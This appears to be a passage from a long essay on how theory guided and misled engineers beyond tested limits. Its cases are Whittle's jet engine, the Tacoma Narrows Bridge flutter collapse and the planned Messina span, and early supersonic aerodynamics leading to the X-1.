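Bramson calculated the temperature and speed of the air passing through a hypothetical engine at 500 miles per hour and 69,000 feet. The air arrives at 220 K. Ramming warms it to 245 K, the compressor raises it to 464 K, and the burning fuel heats it to 1,092 K. It leaves the turbine at 873 K and the nozzle at 623 K, with a speed of 2,320 feet per second at the nozzle exit. The aeroplane moves at 733 feet per second, so each pound of air per second gives (2,320 − 733)/32.2 = 49.3 pounds of thrust. A 2,000-pound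 aeroplane with a drag of 111 pounds would therefore need 2.25 pounds of air per second.

These figures assumed that the compressor was 80% efficient and the turbine 75%. Bramson found published tests of similar compressors that reached only 73%, and regarded 80% as "a probability, but by no means a certainty". So he repeated the calculation with both components at 60%. High-altitude flight would still be possible, but the engine would need about twice as much air and nearly twice as much fuel for the same work. This second calculation was probably more useful to the investors than the first, because it showed how far off Whittle's least certain numbers could be before the idea failed. In March 1936, Whittle and his backers formed a company, Power Jets, with an initial £2,000.

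### Von Ohain, and a simpler compressor

In Germany, Hans von Ohain independently developed much the same engine as Whittle, and his flew first. Cohen and Knell record that it powered the world's first turbojet flight, in a Heinkel He 178 on 27 August 1939. Whittle's engine first flew in the Gloster E.28/39 on 15 May 1941.

Theory came before the working jet engine, the reverse of the order in LeCun's list of inventions. Thermodynamics gave Whittle a reason to build an engine that nobody had seen run. Melvill Jones, the professor who supervised him at Cambridge, recalled that support was hard to find because a jet would be inefficient at the cruising speeds of the time. Whittle had foreseen that better streamlining would raise those speeds enough for the jet to outperform the propeller. Jones had little doubt that somebody else would eventually have developed the jet engine, but guessed that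 without Whittle it would have reached Britain several years later. His guess and von Ohain's success show that the invention did not depend on one man, but not whether anybody would have persisted with it without the calculations.

Both pioneers used a centrifugal compressor, which flings air outwards from a spinning wheel, rather than Griffith's axial type, which passes air along the shaft through many rows of small aerofoil blades. Cumpsty explains that engineers already knew something about centrifugal machines from pumps, and that a centrifugal compressor will produce a substantial rise in pressure however bad its aerodynamic design. An axial compressor depends far more on good aerodynamic design. So the first jet engines succeeded partly because their designers chose a compressor that required less theory.

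Axial compressors became standard in larger engines during the 1950s because they can be narrower and more efficient. Designers at the time could not realistically calculate the flow inside a row of blades, which became possible only in the late 1980s. They used theory to choose the angles and speeds of the air entering and leaving each row, and relied on rules fitted to tests of standard blade shapes for the flow within it.

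### Buckingham's negative verdict

Theory had also led to the opposite advice. Edgar Buckingham, the physicist known for the pi theorem, studied jet propulsion at the US Bureau of Standards at the request of the Army's Air Service. His report, *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, is dated March 1922 and was published in 1923. He analyzed a design without a turbine, in which a piston engine drives a piston compressor that feeds air to a combustion chamber and a nozzle. He assumed sea-level air pressure and compared the jet with a propeller that was 70% efficient at every speed.

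At 200 miles per hour, about the highest speed that aeroplanes had reached, he calculated that a jet would burn 5.2 times as much fuel as an engine driving a propeller for the same useful power. At 250, the highest speed he thought likely in the near future, it would burn 4.2 times as much. The jet's engine and compressor would also weigh at least 1.5 times as much as an ordinary aircraft engine of the same power. He concluded that jet propulsion "of the sort here considered" had no prospect of ever being of practical value, even to the military.

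His explanation of the waste was correct. The thrust of a jet depends on its mass times its speed, but the energy that it carries away depends on the square of its speed, so it is cheaper to push a lot of air gently than a little air hard. If one ignores the small mass of the fuel, the share of the jet's energy that helps the aeroplane along is

2 / (1 + jet speed / aircraft speed).

Buckingham's jet left at about a mile per second, or 3,600 miles per hour. At a flying speed of 250 the share is only 13%. For the engine that Bramson checked, with a slower jet and a faster aeroplane, it is 48%. Converting Buckingham's fuel rates into the same units as Bramson's makes the two reports easy to compare:

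| Propulsion | Conditions | Share of fuel energy that becomes useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Buckingham's propeller | Sea level, any speed | 19% |
| Buckingham's jet | Sea level, 250 mph | 4.5% |
| Whittle's engine, in Bramson's report | Sea level, 125 mph | 4.5% |
| Whittle's engine, in Bramson's report | 69,000 feet, 500 mph | 17% |

Whittle would have agreed with Buckingham that a jet engine was a poor way to fly at 125 miles per hour near the ground. They disagreed because they considered different flying conditions, and Buckingham had based his on the aeroplanes he knew.

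Extending Buckingham's formula to 500 miles per hour gives a ratio of about 2.3, so his jet would still have been less efficient than a propeller that stayed 70% efficient. No propeller of the period could stay that efficient at that speed. The loss of propeller efficiency near the speed of sound was an omitted effect that did not matter at 250 miles per hour but was decisive at 500. Buckingham also assumed an unsuitable design, which burned one pound of fuel with every 15 of air and so produced a very hot, very fast jet. Whittle had to protect his turbine blades, so his first design used about 72 pounds of air for each pound of fuel, which gave a cooler, slower jet. Buckingham had considered using more air, but rejected it because he calculated that the loss in producing the jet would exceed the gain from slowing it. His design compressed the air with a piston engine, so more air also meant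 a larger and heavier engine.

Buckingham's thermodynamics was sound. He estimated that his fuel rates were right to within 20%, and he limited his verdict to one kind of jet and to the flying speeds then in prospect. He did overreach when he dismissed a colleague's different scheme without analysing it. Anyone who read the report as a general case against jets went further still, because its calculation covered only one kind. Constant's idea has the same weakness. A presumptive anomaly depends on somebody guessing which future conditions will matter, and Buckingham could not work out from thermodynamics how fast people would want to fly. His remedy for the waste, moving more air at a lower speed, is how the large fans on modern airliner engines save fuel.

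### Combustion and blades

Bramson covered combustion in one line of his calculation, as a temperature rise of 628 K at constant pressure. He wrote that the combustion chamber and burners called for no special comment, and that "ordinary skilful design" should solve any minor problems. He expected the most serious difficulties at the roots of the turbine blades, where heat combines with centrifugal force, and the next most serious in the compressor's rotor and from vibration.

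Whittle felt confident about the compressor and the turbine but "rather out of [his] depth" with combustion. The engine had to burn fuel in a small space, in fast-moving air, much more intensely than anyone had done before. Thermodynamics gives the temperature after burning, but it doesn't show how to keep the flame alight or stop it from spreading into the turbine. In 1936 Whittle went round a trade fair looking for help, and most of the makers of oil burners told him that his requirements were far too stringent. He eventually found one willing to try.

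Almost every part of the engine was outside the tested range. Whittle wanted the compressor to raise the pressure by a factor of about four in a single stage, though he knew of none that had exceeded two and a half. At first he planned to test the compressor alone, then add a combustion chamber, then test a turbine, and finally build an engine. Power Jets soon decided that this would be slow and expensive, and built a complete engine straight away.

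Whittle's team began testing the engine on 12 April 1937. It started at the first attempt, then accelerated out of control to about half its design speed, and did so several more times, because fuel had collected unnoticed in the combustion chamber. Once the team had dealt with that, the fuel burned so poorly that opening the fuel control further only produced more flame behind the turbine. The compressor also delivered much less pressure than Whittle had expected, and the way its air entered the combustion chamber seemed to make the burning worse. Late in the series, somebody saw flames through a small hole drilled near the compressor, where the air was flowing backwards. After months of modifications, the engine had reached 13,600 revolutions per minute, against a design speed of 17,750. Because the parts had never run together in a complete engine before, it was hard to tell which was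 at fault.

Whittle later said that the combustion problem dominated practically all the testing. In the lecture extracts that Cohen and Knell reproduce, he describes two "heartbreaking" years spent on a system that turned the fuel to vapour before burning it. Power Jets finally abandoned that system for a combustion chamber from the oil company Shell that sprayed the fuel in as fine droplets, but the new chamber also needed intensive development.

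Bramson was right to worry about the turbine. He had calculated how slowly a suitable steel would stretch under heat and load, but he could only warn about vibration. A turbine failure ended the second version of the engine on its ninth run, after half an hour at 13,000 revolutions per minute. The third version ran from October 1938 until its turbine disc broke up in February 1941. Cohen and Knell credit Nimonic 80, a nickel alloy developed by the Mond Nickel company, with eventually curing the blade failures. The work had cost the British government £1.3 million by the time a Whittle engine flew, according to the Engineering Case Library.

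## Long suspension bridges: what structural analysis allowed and what it left out

Early 20th-century bridge engineers also used calculation to go well beyond what anyone had built. The roadway of a suspension bridge, called the deck, hangs on hangers from cables that pass over two towers and are anchored on land. Engineers could use theory to predict reliably how the cables would behave at much longer spans. The theory also gave them good reasons to make the deck lighter and thinner. In 1940, one of these decks twisted in a moderate gale until it broke apart.

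### The pull in the cable

Suppose each metre of a span *L* carries a load *w*, and the cable hangs a distance *f* (the sag) below the tower tops at midspan. One half of the span carries a load of *wL*/2, centred *L*/4 from its tower, so its turning effect about the tower top is *wL*/2 × *L*/4 = *wL*²/8. At midspan the cable is horizontal, and the other half can only pull on it sideways. This pull, *H*, acts at a distance *f* below the tower top and has a turning effect of *Hf*. The two must balance, so

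*H* = *wL*²/8*f*.

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, had a main span of 853 metres. According to figures in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2022), each of its two cables supported 4,580 kilograms per metre, including its own weight and half the deck's. With a sag of 70 metres, the pull in each cable comes to 58 million newtons, the weight of about 6,000 tonnes.

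The same formula gives the longest span a cable can reach carrying only its own weight. If the sag is one tenth of the span, the horizontal pull is 1.25*wL*. At each tower the cable also supports half its own weight, so the tension there is √(1.25² + 0.5²)*wL*, or about 1.35*wL*. A thicker cable is stronger but proportionally heavier, so the stress from its own weight doesn't depend on its thickness. Steel weighs about 77,000 newtons per cubic metre, so this stress is about 0.104 megapascals (MPa, or million newtons per square metre) for each metre of span.

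Wire with a strength of 1,800 MPa would therefore break under its own weight at a span of about 17 kilometres. Designers need a safety margin, and if they limit the working stress to 800 MPa, the cable reaches that limit at about 7.7 kilometres, even without a deck.

| Span | Stress from cable's own weight | Share of 800 MPa | Cable needed per tonne of deck and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 104 MPa | 13% | 0.15 tonnes |
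| 2,000 m | 207 MPa | 26% | 0.35 tonnes |
| 3,300 m | 342 MPa | 43% | 0.75 tonnes |
| 5,000 m | 518 MPa | 65% | 1.8 tonnes |
| 7,000 m | 726 MPa | 91% | 9.8 tonnes |

No bridge has a span close to 7.7 kilometres, so engineers know this limit only from calculation, as with the limit for the stone pillars. Stronger wire or taller towers would raise the limit, and engineers can calculate the increase from the formula.

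### Why a heavy cable stiffens the deck

A hanging cable changes shape when its load shifts. If heavy traffic fills one half of a span, that half sinks and the other half rises. Builders therefore ran a stiff girder or truss (a framework of steel bars) along the deck to spread the load. *On the well-posedness and efficient approximation for the classical Melan equation* (2026) traces the theory from Navier's 1823 work on unstiffened bridges, through Rankine's elastic theory of stiffened bridges, to the *deflection theory* that the Austrian engineer Josef Melan published in 1888.

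In the elastic theory, engineers calculated the forces as if the cable kept its original shape. The girder then had to provide all the resistance to an uneven load. Melan took the change of shape into account. A taut cable resists anything that bends it out of its curve, much as a tight guitar string resists a finger. For a load that pushes one half of the span down while the other half rises, the pull in the cables hardly changes, and Melan's equation reduces to

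*p* = *EI v*⁗ − *H v*″.

Here *p* is the extra load per metre, *v* is how far the deck sinks, *EI* is the girder's bending stiffness and *H* is the combined pull of the cables. Each dash means taking the rate of change along the span once, so *v*″ is the change in the cable's curvature. The first term is the girder's resistance to the load, and the second is the cables' resistance.

The Tacoma bridge's cables provided far more stiffness than its girder. An S-shaped load peaking at one tonne per metre would move the deck by 1.53 metres with the girder and 1.55 metres without it. Leaving out the cable term, as the elastic theory does, gives 106 metres, which means only that the girder could not have resisted this load alone.

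The equation also shows that doubling the span halves the cables' resistance but divides the girder's by 16, if the proportions of the cable and the weight per metre stay the same. The girder therefore adds less resistance on a longer bridge, while greater weight increases the resistance of the cables. Designers following a fitted rule that set the girder's depth as a fraction of the span would instead have kept adding steel to the girder as spans grew.

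Leon Moisseiff, an engineer in New York, applied the deflection theory to the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909. *Existence, uniqueness, and approximability of solutions to the classical Melan equation* (Wang, 2025) calls it the first suspension bridge designed by this method and credits the savings with making long spans practical. In 1929 the world's longest span was 564 metres. Two years later, Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge opened with a span of 1,067 metres and no stiffening truss. It is still standing. Theory had given Ammann a reason to nearly double the record and to omit a part that every rule of thumb required.

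### The collapse at Tacoma Narrows

Moisseiff's Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened on 1 July 1940. Its span was shorter than the George Washington Bridge's, so it was inside the tested range by the measure that most people watched. The novelty was in its deck and girders. The deck had only two lanes, and was 12 metres wide and very light. The girders along its edges were solid plates 2.4 metres deep, or 1/356 of the span. The Engineer's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows bridge* describes it as the first suspension bridge of its type with plate girders in place of open trusses, so the wind could not blow through and had to pass above and below the deck.

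Designers did allow for wind. Scanlan's *Modern Approaches to Solution of the Wind Problems of Long Span Bridges* describes the traditional method, which was to choose a pressure and apply it steadily to the side of the structure. By that method, the wind that destroyed the bridge should have been harmless. A wind of 18 metres per second (40 miles per hour) exerts a pressure of about 200 newtons per square metre. Even doubled to account for the drag of a blunt shape, this pressure would push sideways on a girder 2.4 metres deep with a force of under 1,000 newtons per metre, about 1% of the bridge's weight per metre.

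The deck moved up and down in light winds from the start, and drivers sometimes saw the cars ahead of them almost disappear. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, engineers had already determined that this vertical motion limited itself and was unlikely to cause trouble. On 7 November the bridge was again moving vertically when, shortly after 10 a.m., it suddenly began to twist. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) reports that Frederick Farquharson, a professor studying the oscillations, timed the last of them at 12 cycles a minute. The deck tilted by as much as 45 degrees. At 11:02 a 600-foot section fell, and about six minutes later nearly all the rest of the main span followed. Without that weight, the towers leaned 12 feet towards the anchorages, according to Structure magazine (2022). The only casualty was a dog in a stranded car.

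Wind had done such damage before. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) lists the Brighton Chain Pier in 1836 and the Wheeling Suspension Bridge in 1854 among earlier collapses with twisting motion, so the effect omitted at Tacoma had been on record for a century. Deep, open trusses had probably protected many of the bridges in between, whether or not their builders intended it, because they add stiffness and let the wind through. Moisseiff's theory explained how a girder helps a bridge carry traffic and showed that a long bridge needs very little girder for this, but it gave no reason to keep the girder for any other purpose.

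This is a problem for the view that theory makes extrapolation safe. A builder who had copied older proportions would have spent more money, but the bridge would probably have stood. Ammann, who sat on the federal board that investigated the collapse, thought that structures larger than any built before raise problems for which neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide. He thought engineers must then rely on judgement and accept that progress will involve some failures.

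### Flutter is different from resonance

The motion that destroyed the bridge was *flutter*, in which the deck's own movement creates the wind force that keeps the movement going. The MIT notes describe it with a short equation for the angle *θ* by which the deck has twisted:

*θ*″ + *bθ*′ + *ω*²*θ* = *F*.

Each dash marks a rate of change in time, so *θ*′ is the speed of twisting. The damping *b* represents friction and other energy losses in the structure, *ω* sets the deck's natural frequency, and *F* is the twisting effect of the wind.

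In resonance, *F* has a rhythm of its own that happens to match the deck's, like a parent pushing a swing at the right moments. If the force peaks at *F*₀, the twist grows until the damping removes as much energy in each cycle as the pushes supply, and it levels off at *F*₀/(*bω*). In flutter there is no outside rhythm. The wind can be perfectly steady, and *F* arises because the deck is moving. To a fair approximation *F* = *aθ*′, where *a* depends on the wind speed. Moving this term to the left gives

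*θ*″ + (*b* − *a*)*θ*′ + *ω*²*θ* = 0.

At low wind speeds *a* is negative, so the wind helps damp the deck's motion. At higher speeds *a* becomes positive, and once it exceeds *b* the total damping is negative and each twist is larger than the one before. Engineers measure damping as a percentage of the amount that would stop the deck from oscillating at all. If the total is minus 1%, each twist is about 6.5% larger than the last. A deck that takes five seconds per cycle would go from a twist of 1 degree to 45 degrees in about five minutes, if nothing else limited the motion.

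*Tacoma Bridge Failure*, by the physicists Daniel Green and William Unruh, compares the bridge to a clarinet or a violin, which vibrates when a player blows or bows steadily. On the Tacoma deck, eddies formed at the upwind edge and drifted across as the deck tilted. Above a certain wind speed, they pushed, on balance, in the direction the deck was already turning. Song and colleagues cite an estimate by Larsen (2000) that this critical speed is about four times the product of the twisting frequency and the deck's width. For 12 cycles a minute and a width of 12 metres, that is 9.6 metres per second, about half the speed of the wind on the day of the collapse.

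The structural part of the theory was sound. Using the cable tension and masses that Song and colleagues list, and ignoring the wind, one can calculate that the deck's natural frequency in an S-shaped twist was 11.5 cycles a minute, close to the 12 that Farquharson measured. This calculation gives the frequency of the motion that destroyed the bridge, but it does not show that a steady wind would make that motion grow.

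Many people learned that resonance destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. *The New York Times* blamed resonance two days after the collapse, and a popular teaching film and a leading physics textbook did the same in the 1960s. The example has since been used in arguments about AI. Engineers have objected to the resonance explanation for decades. Billah and Scanlan (1991), in a preface reproduced on *Mark Ketchum's Bridge Aerodynamics Page*, insist that resonance and self-excitation are fundamentally different, both physically and mathematically. Eddies would have left a stationary deck about once a second, roughly five times too fast to match the twisting. Resonance would also have peaked at one wind speed and faded above it, whereas the tendency to twist increases as the wind gets stronger.

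It is still not settled why the bridge's motion changed suddenly from vertical to twisting. Song and colleagues simulated the air around the whole deck on a grid of 13 billion points. They found that the earlier vertical motion did involve eddies forming in time with the bridge's movement, and that flutter then made the twisting grow. However, the Reynolds number of their simulated flow was about 300 times too low, because their computers could not handle the real value. Several mathematicians instead attribute the sudden change to the structure, because in their equations a large vertical motion transfers its energy to a twisting one without wind. Their models assume the bridge is already moving, so they cannot account for the whole event, but they may explain part of why the motion changed so abruptly.

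### A valid proof that would not have helped

An engineer in 1939 who wanted to prove the deck stable could have multiplied each term of the equation by *θ*′ to find how the energy of the motion changes. Damping removes energy at a rate of *bθ*′², and the wind adds it at a rate of *Fθ*′. If *F* varies only with time and never exceeds *F*₀, the loss grows with the square of the twisting speed, while the gain grows only in proportion to it. Once the deck twists fast enough, damping removes energy faster than the wind adds it. The motion therefore stays within a limit that the engineer could calculate and design for.

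This proof is sound and covers gusts of every rhythm, including the one that causes resonance, but it does not cover flutter. With *F* = *aθ*′, the wind adds energy at a rate of *aθ*′², which also grows with the square of the speed, so if *a* is larger than *b*, the energy added always exceeds the losses. Checking the algebra again would not have revealed the problem. The engineer needed to know that the force depends on the motion, which is a fact about air that can't be worked out by reasoning about steel and cables.

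Aircraft engineers already knew about flutter. Scanlan (2002) recalls in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* that the wings and tails of First World War aircraft fluttered, and that by the later 1930s researchers had a firm mathematical theory of flutter for thin wings. Bridge designers had no tradition of consulting that theory, but the board that investigated the Tacoma Narrows failure included an aerodynamicist, Theodore von Kármán. For its report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Kármán and Woodruff, 1941), the board could draw on wind-tunnel tests at Caltech of a short model of the deck, which showed how the model's damping changed as it twisted in the wind.

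### Measuring the missing forces

The first attempt to repair the theory failed. In 1948 Friedrich Bleich, a professor at Columbia University, analysed the Tacoma collapse with the equations for thin wings. Scanlan calls this a clear misapplication. The equations described the right effect, but they hold only where air follows the surface, as it does on a wing, and air breaks away from the sharp edges of a bridge deck.

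Nobody could calculate the forces on such a blunt shape from first principles, so Scanlan and his students measured them. Their method, which he and Tomko published in 1971, works roughly like this:

1. Build a short, rigid piece of the deck, typically at a scale between 1:25 and 1:100, and hang it on springs in a wind tunnel.
2. Set it moving and record how quickly the motion dies away, first in still air and then at a series of wind speeds.
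3. From the differences, work out how much force the air exerts for a given motion. Express the results as dimensionless numbers, which engineers call *flutter derivatives*.
4. Put these numbers into the equations of motion for the full bridge, with its own masses and stiffness, and find the wind speed at which the total damping falls to zero.

The most important of these numbers for a bridge like Tacoma is *A*₂*, which describes damping in twist. The twisting effect of the air on each metre of deck is *ρB*⁴*ωA*₂**θ*′, where *ρ* is the density of air and *B* the width of the deck. For Tacoma's dimensions, a value of only 0.12 would cancel structural damping of 1%. Scanlan found that on many bridge decks *A*₂* changes from negative to positive as the wind rises. He also found that the results for decks differ so much from those for wings that it is incorrect to use wing data for bridges.

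A section model has to match only the deck's shape, because the engineer enters the bridge's weight and stiffness in the calculation afterwards. As in Froude's ship tests, engineers use theory to scale the model's results to full size, but they still have to fit the wind forces to measurements.

Designers also learned from the tests that open grids in the roadway let air pass between the lower and upper sides, that thin streamlined decks disturb the flow less, and that resistance to twisting nearly always helps. In the 1950s, tests of a section model showed that the Golden Gate Bridge, which had opened in 1937, was also at risk, because the model was strongly unstable in twist. Engineers added a lower layer of bracing around 1955, but in 2002 Scanlan still considered the bridge's stability only marginally acceptable.

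### Longer spans since, and the Messina design

Greater length makes flutter harder to avoid. If the cables provide nearly all the stiffness, the frequency of an S-shaped motion depends mainly on the sag, as a pendulum's depends on its length. Hanging Tacoma's deck from cables with a sag of 330 metres instead of 70 would slow its twisting by a factor of at least √(330/70), or about 2.2, and the wind speed at which flutter begins would fall by the same factor. The frequencies of twisting and vertical motion also move closer together as the cables become heavier relative to the deck. Using the cable weights in the table above and ignoring the deck's own stiffness, the ratio of twisting frequency to vertical frequency falls from about 1.5 at a span of 1,000 metres to 1.3 at 3,300. Scanlan found that a higher ratio generally makes a bridge more stable.

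Japan's Akashi Kaikyo Bridge, which opened in 1998, has a span of 1,991 metres. Scanlan's original equations covered vertical motion and twisting, but researchers found from models and calculations that they also had to include the deck's sideways sway for this bridge. This brought the number of flutter derivatives to 18. Two separate teams then predicted the response of a 1:100 model of the whole bridge to well within 10%. That is good evidence that tests on a piece of deck can be used to predict how a complete structure will behave, although both were models.

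The Reynolds number in a wind tunnel test can be several orders of magnitude lower than on the real bridge. Engineers usually assume that the forces still scale correctly, because air separates at a deck's sharp edges whatever the Reynolds number. This assumption worried Scanlan, who called it "mostly unverified". He also noted that nobody had reported a collapse comparable to Tacoma since 1940, which suggests that the error has not been disastrous at the spans built so far.

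Turkey's 1915 Çanakkale Bridge, which opened in 2022, holds the record span at 2,023 metres. Italy plans a span 63% longer across the Strait of Messina. Philenews' *Πράσινο φως για τη γέφυρα-μαμούθ της Μεσογείου* describes a single span of 3.3 kilometres carrying six lanes of traffic and two railway tracks, within a €14.4 billion project. The relative increase is smaller than the one Ammann made in 1931, and the span is less than half the length at which a cable under the working stress above could carry only itself, so strength is not the main uncertainty.

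In a statement reported in LaC News24's *Ponte, la società Stretto di Messina replica a Caminiti*, the company in charge, Stretto di Messina, says that laboratories tested the design in seven wind tunnels in five countries, and that the American firm Parsons checked it separately with different methods of calculation. Agreement among seven tunnels helps guard against a careless measurement or a peculiarity of one laboratory. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the Reynolds number, since all seven test at reduced scale and are likely to fall short of the full-size bridge's value.

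The statement was a reply to Giusy Caminiti, mayor of Villa San Giovanni on the Calabrian side. In CityNow's *Ponte sullo Stretto, Caminiti* (2026), she calls the revision of the 2004 design superficial and argues that two decades of scientific progress required a real update. The company answers that it updated the design in 2024.

Construction of the bridge has not begun. Objections from Italy's Court of Auditors set the project back by eight months in late 2025, according to Il Post's *Il progetto del ponte sullo Stretto è tornato indietro di otto mesi* (2025). In August 2026 the national public works council voted unanimously to let the detailed engineering design go ahead, according to il Giornale's *Ponte sullo Stretto, via libera unanime alla progettazione esecutiva* (2026). StrettoWeb's *Ponte sullo Stretto, Salvini svela i tempi a Porta a Porta* (2026) reports that on 2 December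 the infrastructure minister, Matteo Salvini, said the project still needed approval from CIPESS, the government's economic planning committee, and then from the Court of Auditors. He expected decisions early in 2027.

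## Supersonic flight: theory, wind tunnels and step-by-step flight tests

Moisseiff could not tell from the equations for suspension bridges that they left out the force that would destroy his deck. Aircraft designers in the 1930s, by contrast, knew they were approaching speeds their theory did not cover, because their formulas for lift gave infinite answers at the speed of sound. They soon found that their wind tunnels did not cover those speeds either. A piloted aeroplane first flew faster than sound in 1947, more than twenty years before anyone could solve the equations for speeds just above and below the speed of sound.

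### Lift below and above the speed of sound

An aircraft's *Mach number*, *M*, is its speed divided by the speed of sound, which is about 761 miles per hour at sea level. Engineers express lift as a dimensionless *lift coefficient*, the lift divided by the wing's area and by half the air's density times the square of the speed. At low speeds this coefficient depends on the shape of the wing and the angle at which it meets the air, but hardly at all on the Mach number. At higher speeds the air's density changes noticeably as it flows past, and the coefficient rises. As Anderson recounts in *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier*, Hermann Glauert published a correction for this in Britain in 1927, which Ludwig Prandtl had already derived in Germany. It multiplies the low-speed coefficient by

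1/√(1 − *M*²).

For speeds above that of sound, Jakob Ackeret worked out in the 1920s that a thin, flat wing has a lift coefficient of

4*α*/√(*M*² − 1),

where *α* is the wing's angle to the oncoming air, in radians. The low-speed value for the same wing is 2π*α*.

Suppose an engineer without these formulas had measured lift only at low speeds and found that the lift coefficient grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5*M*². The table compares the coefficients predicted by the theory and by this fitted rule, as multiples of the low-speed value. The theoretical value in the last row comes from Ackeret's formula.

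| Mach number | Theory | Fitted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 3.20 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 3.00 |

The fitted rule works well within its tested range. When *M* is small, the two formulas are almost identical, so more low-speed tests would only have increased the engineer's trust in the rule. At Mach 2, however, the fitted rule gives eight times as much lift as Ackeret's formula. Above the speed of sound, pressure changes cannot travel upstream, so the air ahead of the wing stays undisturbed until the wing reaches it. Low-speed measurements do not show this change.

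At Mach 0.95, however, neither column is right. Around 1918 two US Army engineers, Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales, built a wind tunnel that reached 465 miles per hour, to study propeller tips. When they set one wing section at eight degrees to the air, its lift coefficient dropped sharply at 350 miles per hour, or about Mach 0.46. They found that drag also rose steeply at such speeds, and that thinner sections could go faster before this happened. In 1933 John Stack, an engineer at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aeronautical research agency, concluded from his own tests that the available theory was accurate enough only below the speed at which the flow broke down. Over the range where Glauert's formula works, it often differs little from the fitted rule.

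### Why theory and wind tunnels failed together

In deriving his formula, Glauert assumed that the wing disturbs the air only slightly, so that the Mach number *M* is practically the same everywhere. The formula then depends on 1 − *M*². At Mach 0.5 this equals 0.75, and if the air speeds up by 5% as it passes over the wing, it falls to 0.72. At Mach 0.95 it is only 0.0975, and the same 5% brings the air over the wing to the speed of sound, where 1 − *M*² is zero. The formula therefore omits a local change in speed that is harmless at Mach 0.5 but decisive at Mach 0.95.

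If the aeroplane goes faster still, a pocket of supersonic air forms over the wing. It ends in a *shock wave*, an extremely thin layer in which the pressure jumps. The shock makes the slow air next to the surface break away, so the wing loses lift and meets much more drag. To calculate this, an engineer has to work out the subsonic flow, the supersonic flow and the boundary between them at the same time. Anderson writes that no one could solve the equations until the 1970s, when supercomputers could solve them numerically.

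An engineer can still use the theory to estimate where it will fail. If the air over a wing speeds up by at most 22% when the aeroplane flies slowly, Glauert's correction implies that this air will first reach the speed of sound when the aeroplane flies at about Mach 0.72. The theory doesn't show what will happen at higher flight speeds.

In NACA experiments in the 1920s, Lyman Briggs and Hugh Dryden measured the pressure at 13 points on a small wing section and painted it with oil. Both tests showed that the air was breaking away from the upper surface. In 1934 Stack and Eastman Jacobs photographed the cause, a shock wave on the wing. According to Anderson, Theodore Theodorsen, the NACA's best theoretician, dismissed the shocks in these tests as an "optical illusion" because the oncoming air was slower than sound. Physicists had known the equations for shock waves since the 19th century,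 and Theodorsen knew the theory but misjudged where it applied.

Other people took the infinite answers literally. Young (1997), in *Meeting the Challenge of Supersonic Flight*, writes that calculations seemed to show drag becoming infinite at Mach 1. In 1935 the British researcher W. F. Hilton showed a journalist a graph of drag that shot up "like a barrier" near the speed of sound, and the next day's newspapers wrote of a "sound barrier". Extending the measured curve gave much the same wrong impression as the theory. Bullets had been flying faster than sound for decades, so drag could not be infinite at Mach 1. The theory gave an infinite answer only because its assumptions no longer held there.

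Wind tunnels failed in the same range of speeds. A model partly blocks the tunnel, so the air speeds up to get past it. If the passage narrows by a small fraction, the air's speed rises by that fraction divided by 1 − *M*², where *M* is the Mach number. A narrowing of 0.1% therefore adds 0.13% to the speed at Mach 0.5, but about 1% at Mach 0.95. Once the air beside the model reaches the speed of sound, no more can get through, however powerful the fan, and the tunnel *chokes*. A tunnel chokes at Mach 0.8 when the model blocks 3.7% of it, and at Mach 0.95 when the model blocks only 0.2%, which in a tunnel eight feet across is a disc less than five inches wide. Shock waves also bounced off the walls and back onto the model. Young says the tunnels were useless between Mach 0.8 and 1.2, and Mason (2006), in *Configuration Aerodynamics*, calls the results of such tests completely wrong.

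Engineers normally use theory and wind tunnels as separate checks on each other. But both were least reliable near the speed of sound, the range designers most needed to understand, because small disturbances have large effects there.

### Swept wings

Theory did provide one important way around the problem, which was to sweep the wings back. The German aerodynamicist Adolf Busemann proposed this in 1935, at the conference in Rome where Jacobs showed the NACA's photographs of shock waves. Busemann was concerned with supersonic flight, but the argument also applies just below the speed of sound. Robert T. Jones of the NACA reached the idea independently in 1945.

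If friction is ignored, a very long wing sliding along its own length, like a ruler along the edge of a table, pushes no air aside and changes no pressures. The pressures on a wing therefore depend only on the part of the airflow that crosses it at right angles to its leading edge. If the wing is swept back by an angle *Λ* and flies at Mach number *M*, the Mach number of that part is *M* cos *Λ*.

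For an aeroplane flying at Mach 0.9 with 35° of sweep, the component of the airflow perpendicular to the wing is at Mach 0.9 × cos 35° = 0.74. In the ideal case, a wing section that works well up to Mach 0.74 can then be used at Mach 0.9. Lift depends on the square of the same reduced speed, and cos² 35° is 0.67, so the swept wing produces about a third less lift at a given angle of attack unless it is made larger.

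Busemann and Jones used a simple causal argument to bring the wing back into a range of speeds where wind tunnels worked and Glauert's formula held, so they did not have to solve the equations for mixed flow. But they assumed an infinitely long wing with nothing attached to it. Air flows differently at the tips of a real wing and where the wing joins the fuselage. The designers of the F-86 Sabre, an American fighter that first flew in October 1947, nevertheless swept its wings back 35°.

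### The X-1

By then some fighters could reach the dangerous speeds in a dive. In November 1941 Ralph Virden, a test pilot for Lockheed, died when he could not pull his P-38 out of one. Stack traced the problem to a shock wave that reduced the wing's lift. The air behind the wing then flowed downwards less steeply, so the tail lifted more and pushed the nose further down. He proposed a small flap under the wing to maintain its lift. Diving was a bad way to explore these speeds because gravity supplied power that the pilot could not cut.

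NACA engineers used three substitutes for wind tunnels. They dropped models from a bomber at 30,000 feet, fired others on rockets, and fixed small wings on top of a fighter's wing, where the airflow became supersonic when the fighter reached Mach 0.81 in a dive. The results gave them a rough idea of the drag. Stack and Ezra Kotcher, an engineer with the Army Air Forces, both wanted a research aeroplane, but the NACA wanted a jet that would approach Mach 1 gradually and gather data, while the Army wanted a rocket aeroplane that would soon exceed it. The Army was paying, and in March 1945 it gave Bell Aircraft the contract for what became the X-1.

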